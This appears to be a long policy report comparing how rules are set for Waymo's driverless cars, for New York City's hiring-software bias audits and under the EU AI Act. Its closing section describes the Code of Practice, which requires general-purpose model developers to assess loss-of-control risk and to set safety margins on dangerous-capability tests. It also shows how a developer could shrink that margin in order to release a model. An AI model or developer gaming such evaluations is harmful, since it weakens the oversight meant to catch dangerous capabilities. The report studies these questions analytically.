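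The advantage varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where there were few crashes. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes over different years. The baseline probably matters too, because IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including quieter places where Waymo's cars seldom went.

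The result also depends on which kind of crash is counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier Waymo comparison over 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported ones. Even so, I don't think a reasonable choice of baseline would eliminate Waymo's advantage on city streets. Waymo says these figures aren't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. It says it uses its own safety framework and safety case to decide whether a software release is safe enough.

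### Illegal passes of school buses

American states require drivers to stop when a school bus is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing, though the details vary. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped bus in 2025, crossed in front of it near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. The regulator opened an investigation on October 17 after media reports of the incident. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that other incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

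Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had programmed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software that predicted other road users' behavior in a new way. After that change, the software could treat a car that was properly waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on to get out of the way.

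The first known case of a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus was on September 22. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix across the fleet between November 5 and 17. By then the company knew of 12 traffic tickets related to the fault. On December 2 its safety board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. The recall required no repairs because every car already had the new software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo also declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts.

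The problem continued after the fix. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The Waymo car initially behaved better than those drivers, but the remote worker, who was meant to be a safeguard, gave the wrong answer that led it to pass the bus too.

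Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 documented violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and NHTSA said most incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

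None of Waymo's known illegal passes of buses caused a collision, so the crash comparison in the table above doesn't include them.

Waymo's chief safety officer said he was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). That may be true. The 12 citations fell within seven weeks, when the fleet probably drove about 14 million miles. That is more than a million miles per citation, which a typical American would take about 90 years to drive. But miles driven where there are no school buses don't measure how safely the cars behave around them. It would be more useful to compare the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars illegally pass with the share that human drivers illegally pass.

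It also matters whether the fleet counts as 3,000 drivers or one. Twelve tickets in seven weeks for passing school buses would be unremarkable among 3,000 people, but a single driver with that record would probably lose their licence. I think the single driver is the better comparison because all the cars ran the same faulty software, although the fleet drives two million miles a week, far more than one person could.

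### Closed freeway lanes

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways starting November 11, 2026, because of how they had driven, without waiting for a crash. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of the cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and that another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. After the ban, Waymo restricted freeway trips elsewhere too.

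*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on November 30 two recalls covering all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, which the cars had done eight times between October 1 and November 6 and three more times on November 9, without any collisions or injuries. The other was for failing to stay stopped when police used hand signals, a problem Waymo was still working to fix. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes can't be used to defend its freeway driving, because the comparison excludes freeways.

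### Could strict rules cost lives?

The best argument against strict conduct rules is that they might keep automated cars off the road even when they are safer than human drivers. Waymo has estimated that its cars, which drive just over 4 million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. On that estimate, a rule that halved the fleet's driving for a year would lead to about 23 more serious-injury crashes. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled many possible futures and found that allowing automated cars once they are slightly safer than people would usually save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect.

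This is a strong argument against banning a fleet until it never breaks a traffic law, which no human driver could promise either. It is weaker against a narrow restriction, such as the one Texas authorities requested. Based on Waymo's figures for Austin, each million miles driven by humans instead of its cars would lead to about three more injury crashes, most of them minor. The increase would be smaller if some passengers walked or took a bus instead.

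Three injuries are still more than the illegal passes are known to have caused. But 25 documented passes without a collision are weak evidence of safety. Even if each pass had an 11% chance of hitting a child, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of no collisions in 25 passes. The true risk is probably far lower, since the cars' sensors were still working and could detect people in the road. Children may, however, step out from behind a bus because they have learned that traffic stops for it.

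A car can also obey the school bus law without getting worse at avoiding other crashes. Waymo's engineers installed their first fix less than three weeks after deciding to deploy it, and the cars stayed in service throughout. California's freeway order was more disruptive, but Waymo could still carry passengers on the city streets where its safety record is strongest.

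## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a measurement but attaches no limit to it, unlike the rules for drink-driving, aircraft and car exhausts. An employer that uses software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor calculate how the results differ by sex and race, and must publish the figures. The law then allows the employer to keep using the software, whatever the figures are.

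### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to software that uses statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which began enforcing the law in July 2023, defined that phrase narrowly. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore does not cover a company that gives equal weight to a software score and a recruiter's rating.

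An employer can use a covered tool only if it has been audited within the past year. The auditor can't have helped build or sell the tool and can't have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor, but the city doesn't approve auditors. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. Those applicants can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

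The penalty schedule in the Rules of the City of New York sets fines of $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 after that. Each day of use is a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for a year could in theory cost about $546,000.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

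If a tool passes 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 20/30, or 0.67. The auditor calculates this ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. An employer using a tool with a ratio of 0.67 has to publish it, but DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, confirms that the law requires no particular action in response. The guide refers employers to other discrimination laws, which may require action.

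For tools that score applicants without selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss differences at the top of the ranking. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, but the top ten are all men. The ratio between the two groups' shares is 1.0, yet an employer who interviews only the top ten will meet no women.

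The data may also come from several employers, even if they hire for different jobs, so a good average can hide a bad result at one company. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and the choice of demographic groups among the problems they met when they built software to automate the audits. The law doesn't require auditors to check for bias by age or disability.

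One respondent in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* raised a more basic objection, that the audit treats any difference between groups as bias and ignores whether the scores are valid. A lottery among many applicants would have ratios close to 1 but be useless for hiring, while a good test of a skill more common in one group would do worse in the audit.

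### The four-fifths guideline

American employers have calculated this ratio for decades. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a warning sign of discrimination. According to one participant, a panel advising California had picked the figure a few years earlier as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and others who wanted 90%.

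In the terms used here, 0.8 is a threshold, not a limit. The law behind it concerns disparate impact, which is harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral, whether or not anyone intended it. An employer with a low ratio can defend its test by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The rejected applicants can still win if another practice would have served the employer as well and excluded fewer of them. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't guarantee that the employer is safe either, because the guidelines allow smaller differences to count when they are statistically and practically significant.

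That exception is needed because the ratio doesn't reflect how many people applied. The table uses figures from an example in DCWP's rule, with a calculation of whether chance could explain each gap.

| Group | Selected | Most selected group | Impact ratio | Could the gap be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 170 of 390 | White applicants, 412 of 797 | 0.84 | Unlikely (less than 1 time in 100) |
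| Native American women | 7 of 17 | White men, 215 of 412 | 0.79 | Easily |

The gap that probably reflects a real difference passes the guideline. The only ratio below 0.8 in the example is the one for Native American women, and it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them, for a total of eight. The auditor could have omitted that ratio, since the rule makes ratios optional for groups that supply less than 2% of the data.

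Dividing by the highest rate creates another problem when there are many small groups. DCWP's other example has 168 applicants in 14 groups, two of which have only four members. If the scores were random, at least one of those two groups would have three or more members above the median about half the time. When that happened, any group with exactly half its members above the median would have a ratio of 0.67 or less.

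The ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. If 98% of white applicants and 94% of black applicants pass a test, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.96, close to parity, but black applicants fail three times as often.

### Federal retreat in 2025 and 2026

The US government has largely stopped supporting the guideline. A presidential order signed in April 2025 told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, to drop disparate impact claims from its enforcement work (Seyfarth Shaw, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). The EEOC then decided to stop investigating such claims (Epstein Becker Green, *The Death of Disparate Impact*). In a June 9, 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil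 Rights Act.

The Justice Department, announcing the opinion, argued that the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. This is a version of Goodhart's law, because an employer who fears a lawsuit over a low ratio can raise the ratio by quietly favouring applicants from the group with the low rate. The danger would be serious if 0.8 were a hard limit, but it is smaller under a guideline that lets an employer keep a test with a low ratio by showing that the job requires it. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former EEOC leaders object that the opinion's legal basis relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined.

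Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October 2026 the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review. The agency projected in its agenda that the withdrawal would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

Withdrawal would not end employers' liability, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out. Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and workers can sue without the EEOC's help. New York State has also added disparate impact to its human rights law, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

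Local Law 144 doesn't mention 0.8, so it can outlast the guideline. Another federal change may cause it more trouble. The law takes its list of groups from the workforce demographics report that large employers must file each year, and EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish that report. If the EEOC abolishes it, the city will probably need to write its own list.

### What researchers and auditors found

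In *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the Data & Society Research Institute, 155 students searched for disclosures by 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may use no such software, and others may have decided that a recruiter's opinion counts for as much as the software's score. An outsider can't tell these employers from those ignoring the law, a situation for which the researchers coined the term "null compliance".

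By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find 44 public reports, covering 116 audits. Nearly all the audits had ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring software is fair, because an employer with a ratio of 0.5 has a strong reason not to publish a figure that could help a rejected applicant's lawyer.

The New York State Comptroller then examined how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and in December 2025 called the enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also called the city's help line with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law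 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the help line told one caller to complain to the employer.

All 32 companies had published audits, so the review could not have caught an employer that had published nothing. DCWP relied on complaints to find those employers, but applicants who never received a notice are unlikely to know they have grounds to complain.

Vilda Vera Mayuga, then DCWP's commissioner, had told the City Council that her agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). After the state's audit, DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it refused to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to find out why there were so few complaints.

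### No limit, narrow scope or weak enforcement?

The law sets no limit on the ratios, so an employer can learn from its own audit that its software passes women half as often as men, post the result, and change nothing unless somebody sues. This is the law's most obvious fault, but it can't explain why so few audits exist. A ban on tools with ratios below 0.8 would have affected few of the tools with published audits, and it would have given employers with worse ratios another reason to decide that the law didn't cover them. A limit would matter more if every employer published its audit.

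Narrow scope and weak enforcement are better explanations for the missing audits. The law's definition is binding and DCWP could challenge an employer's reading of it, so *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) slightly overstates the case when it describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law applies to them. But a challenge would require proving how much weight a recruiter gave to a score, which is much harder than checking a website for a missing report. Weak enforcement is well documented, but nobody knows how many of the missing audits it explains, because nobody has counted the employers with covered tools.

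The next few years may help to distinguish between these two explanations. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given DCWP a new commissioner, a bigger budget and more staff, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. If DCWP investigates vigorously and few new audits appear, the narrow definition is probably the main obstacle, because inspectors can enforce the law only against conduct it covers.

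### Disclosure at its best

Other disclosure laws have done better. In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, the US Congress required factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they released each year. The law set no limit on the releases. Over roughly the next decade, reported releases of the chemicals originally covered fell by nearly half.

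There is some evidence that publicity contributed. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the first reports lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the reports were published in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose shares had fallen most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

Disclosure does not explain all of the fall in releases. Congress tightened the limits on toxic air pollution in 1990, and factories estimate their own releases. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the factories' reports with air monitor readings and found that some of the large reductions companies had claimed did not appear in the readings.

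Restaurant hygiene grades were for years the favourite example of successful disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the A, B or C grade from their latest inspection. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores improved, that customers responded to the grades, and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

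When Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the admissions in 2019 with more years of data, the effect disappeared. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades began, so admissions in Los Angeles were bound to fall afterwards. They fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. This doesn't refute the finding that customers paid attention to the grades, but it means that higher scores and better-informed customers are poor evidence of less illness.

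Disclosure may work best when combined with a limit. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied water suppliers in Massachusetts, where larger suppliers had to mail customers an annual report that included any breaches of drinking water standards. They estimated in 2008 that this requirement reduced violations by 30% to 44%. Customers can understand that a supplier broke the rules without knowing anything about arsenic, but an applicant who reads "0.74" on an employer's website can't tell from that number whether the employer broke a rule.

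### When publication alone changes behaviour

Publication changes behaviour when someone whose reaction matters to the publisher sees the information in time to act. A diner who sees a restaurant's grade on the door can eat somewhere else. The reader doesn't have to be the person at risk. Few people living beside a chemical plant study its emissions data, but shareholders and journalists do, and managers worry about both.

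Job applicants are in a poor position to do this. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that they can't be expected to find or use the audits and notices. Even an applicant who finds a poor ratio may need the job too much to go elsewhere, and employers with plenty of applicants would hardly notice losing a few.

Employers choosing between software vendors are more likely to use the audits. A company worried about lawsuits has good reason to buy the tool with better ratios, which would encourage vendors to improve them. But a buyer can't easily compare two tools when one vendor's audit pools data from warehouses and another's uses data from a single bank.

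The toxic release law also makes a missing report easier to detect. A factory must report if it belongs to a listed industry, has at least ten full-time employees and handles more than a set quantity of a listed chemical, and an inspector can check all three. New York could get some of this benefit without setting a maximum level of bias by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. DCWP would then have a list of employers to check and a written record of any false claim that the law didn't apply.

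## Bans and technical standards in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans a short list of AI practices and allows a much longer list of "high-risk" systems onto the market if they meet requirements on matters such as risk management and accuracy. The bans apply no matter how well a system performs. High-risk systems must perform adequately on measures such as accuracy, but the Act doesn't specify what levels are adequate. New York City's law, by comparison, only requires employers to publish a figure.

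The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the member states' governments then added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and applies in stages. Most of its duties fall on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own names, and some on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

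### What Article 5 bans

García Majado (2025) explains in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* that lawmakers banned the practices that inevitably put the EU's fundamental rights and values at risk. The table summarizes the ten bans in Article 5.

| Practice | What the ban covers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | None |
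| Exploiting vulnerability | The same distortion and harm, achieved by exploiting age, disability or poverty | None |
| Social scoring | Scoring people on their behaviour or personality, leading to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting | None |
| Predicting crime | Predicting that someone will offend, based solely on profiling or personality | Support for a human assessment already based on verifiable facts |
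| Face databases | Untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV | None |
| Emotion inference | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric sorting | Inferring race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Labelling of lawfully acquired data, some police work |
| Live biometric identification | Police use in public places, such as live facial recognition | Searches for certain victims, imminent threats to life, suspects in listed serious crimes |
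| Sexual deepfakes | Realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent | Providers with adequate safeguards |
| Child sexual abuse material | Generating or altering such material | Providers with adequate safeguards, lawful police work and safety testing |

The first eight bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and the last two since December 2, 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher figure for most companies and the lower figure for small ones. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined €700 million. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extended the lower limit to somewhat larger companies for most offences but not for banned practices.

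### Software that infers workers' emotions

The EU AI Act forbids companies to sell software for detecting emotions in the workplace, for example by listening to call centre staff and flagging anyone who sounds angry. It also forbids employers to use software this way. The only exception in the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* is for systems meant for medical or safety reasons.

The ban on inferring employees' emotions covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. It doesn't cover software that judges the tone of employees' emails, because the words of an email aren't biometric data. A haulage company can also use a camera that detects when a driver is falling asleep, because the Act's preamble classes fatigue as a physical state and not an emotion. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, nevertheless lists tiredness among the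 states that employers may not infer.

Emotion-recognition software for monitoring workers would still be illegal if its accuracy rose from 70% to 99%. The preamble bases the ban on doubts about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and on the imbalance of power between employers and workers. Greater accuracy could resolve the first concern but not the second, and software that detected anger perfectly might be worse for workers than software that did it poorly.

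The call centre may, however, use the same software on its customers, even during a call in which the Act bans using it on the employee. The Act treats the use on customers as high-risk, so the software will eventually have to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy for that purpose.

In February 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines explaining how it reads the bans. Under the guidelines, a call centre can use emotion recognition software to train its staff if the results never reach the personnel department or affect anyone's job. The Commission takes "safety" to mean protecting life and health, so a shop can't use the safety exception to look for nervous employees who might be stealing.

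According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines make clear that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. This assessment is narrower than Kaplow's case-by-case judgement. A regulator has to decide whether a tool infers emotions and whether its purpose is really medical, but doesn't have to weigh the tool's benefits to the employer against the harm to staff, because the legislature has already done that.

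### The 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes

In early 2026, EU governments were negotiating the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant mainly to simplify and delay parts of the Act. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position* that the governments added a ban on sexual deepfakes at the last minute, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the package. The final regulation cites the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

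A company may not sell an app intended for making such images without consent. The provider of a general-purpose image generator breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the images without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" measures to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse. In this report's terms, the Act sets a red line for the specialised app and, for the general tool, a limit on how badly its safeguards may fail.

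The preamble to the European Union's amendments lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. These are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. There is no numerical limit, and no filter stops every attempt, so a regulator or court will have to decide how many failures are acceptable. The standard should become stricter as filters improve, because safeguards are compared with the state of the art.

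Deployers breach Article 5 only if they use a system for the purpose of making the banned material, so an accidental image doesn't count. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use. A teenager who makes fake nudes of a classmate therefore does not breach Article 5, although national criminal law may apply.

The new bans carry the same top-tier penalties as the older ones (ComplexDiscovery, *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*, 2026).

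### Who enforces the bans

National authorities have been able to fine companies over banned practices since August 2, 2025, though many countries were slow to set those authorities up. The 2026 amendments give the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A case about a large AI developer's image generator would therefore usually go to the AI Office, while one about a small nudification app might go to a national authority.

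The European AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, discussed enforcement priorities and recent incidents on September 17, 2026. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the agenda to the operating plan of a regulator that already has a caseload, but an agenda is only evidence of what officials plan to do.

Regulators had punished similar conduct before the Act's bans took effect. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €650,000) for using software that analysed customers' emotions in recorded calls. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a database of faces scraped from the internet. Both authorities applied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Article 5 makes cases like Clearview's simpler, because a regulator no longer has to show that the company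 lacked a lawful reason to process the data.

### How a high-risk system qualifies

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, or has one of the sensitive uses the Act lists. These uses include marking exams, assessing people's credit and screening job applicants, so the Act covers much of the software that New York's law does.

A provider of hiring software will have to work through these steps:

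1. Identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse.
2. Reduce the risks, through the design where possible, and then judge whether the residual risk is "acceptable".
3. Test the software against metrics and probability thresholds chosen beforehand.
4. Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state the figures in the instructions.
5. Document all this, declare that the software complies, and keep monitoring it after sale.

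Providers of hiring software carry out the compliance check themselves. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is €15 million or 3% of turnover.

Suppose tests show that a tool wrongly rejects 8% of suitable men and 11% of suitable women. Among 10,000 suitable applicants of each sex, 300 more women than men would lose their chance of an interview. The same tool would pass the test of a provider that tolerates a gap of up to five percentage points, but fail that of a provider with a two-point threshold. The Act does not settle which threshold is right, though a rejected applicant could still sue under discrimination law.

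Lawmakers had a good reason to leave out a general accuracy figure, because the errors that matter most depend on the use. If 1% of patients have a disease, software that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate but detects no cases. A doctor would want to know how many sick patients the software misses, while a bank checking for fraud may care more about how many honest customers it blocks. But this reasoning would not have prevented the EU from setting separate figures for individual uses, such as exam marking and border control.

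### How technical standards are supposed to fill the gap

Since 1985, the EU legislature has written broad "essential requirements" into product laws and left standards bodies to work out the technical detail. For AI, the main bodies are CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes their standards as translating legal requirements into technical specifications.

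The Commission requests a standard, and a joint CEN-CENELEC committee of experts drafts it. National bodies comment and vote on the draft. The Commission then checks whether the text meets the request and the law, and if so publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The text then becomes a harmonised standard, and a system that follows it gains a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's request, the presumption can cover the Act's articles on risk management and accuracy, as far as the standard deals with them.

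Providers don't have to use the standards. If a provider does follow them, an inspector who challenges its system must show that the system breaks the law despite meeting the standards. A provider that uses its own method must prove that the method is good enough. For some biometric systems, following the standards also lets a provider assess its own system instead of paying an outside assessor.

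CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the standard that ought to explain "acceptable", is still a draft, which the committee sent out for comment in May. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. It requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks they will accept, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider's management is responsible for the policy for setting the criteria. Annexes cover the evidence behind the criteria and the difficult question of how much interference with fundamental rights to accept.

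Lawmakers therefore left the standards bodies to define "acceptable", but under the draft standard, companies define it themselves. If the Commission accepts the draft, the law will presume that a provider has managed its risks properly if it followed the standard's procedure for choosing its own limit. By contrast, Britain's Health and Safety Executive published figures for the top and bottom of its three bands.

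The approach has a precedent in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which contains almost the same sentence about acceptable risk levels. Regulators have relied on that standard for years. But an outside body examines most of the riskier medical devices before sale, and the manufacturer needs clinical evidence. A company selling hiring software faces neither requirement, so more depends on the criteria it chooses.

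The draft also requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which it defines as what people currently accept as good practice. This prevents a company from choosing a far too lenient threshold when its competitors do much better, but it helps less if the whole industry performs badly.

### Late standards and postponed duties

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a revised one of August 2025. That October they adopted a faster procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that receives a positive response during the comment stage can skip the final vote, and the committee will deal with the comments in the next version. If the risk management draft takes this route, an objection that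 it lacks risk levels may not change the first version to gain legal force.

As of October 2026, one harmonised standard was in place. It took legal effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 35 more standards that the CEN-CENELEC committee is still developing, though not all are meant to support the Act.

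CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that this first standard "changes everything". The standard covers how a provider organises itself, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. This should make an inspector's job easier, but a well-organised company can still sell an inaccurate product.

The Omnibus gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

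| High-risk systems | Original date | Revised date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The delay will have effects long after these dates, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. The European Union's amendments clarify that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a model, it can keep selling identical ones. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale indefinitely without meeting the requirements, unless its buyers are public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. Few software companies would keep a design unchanged for long, but there will be disputes about which updates are "significant".

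### The training compute threshold

The Act handles general-purpose models separately because nobody can list all their uses in advance. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days.

A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by simulating attacks, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as large-scale harm to public health or security. It must report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2026.

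The threshold only selects models for closer examination. Crossing it is legal and doesn't mean that a model is dangerous. Training compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an official can check it against records of the chips used. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

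For a typical language model, the number of operations is roughly:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training data

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words), which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released five months later, uses only 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24. It matched or beat Llama 3.1 on many tests, yet it took less than a tenth of the computation to train and fell well below the threshold.

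The threshold has also become less selective. Very few models exceeded it when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, but by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 that did.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to help providers of general-purpose models meet these duties, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

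The safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each one, a signatory defines its own criteria for acceptable risk. These are normally measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under those criteria. The Code builds on safety frameworks that several AI companies had already written.

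Signatories must also add a safety margin to allow for errors in their tests, improvements in the model after testing and failures of safeguards. Suppose a developer decides that a model scoring 60% on a virology test would give dangerous help. If the testers may have underestimated the model by 10 points, and better prompting could add another 5 after release, the developer should act at 45%. The Code does not set the size of the margin, so a developer that wanted to release a model scoring 50% could decide that its testers were unlikely to be wrong by as much as 5 points.

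Dividing responsibility within the company is one check on this temptation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the Code's requirement to assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The manager who wants to launch a model shouldn't also be the one who confirms it is safe. The study relates the requirement to good practice in other safety-critical industries.

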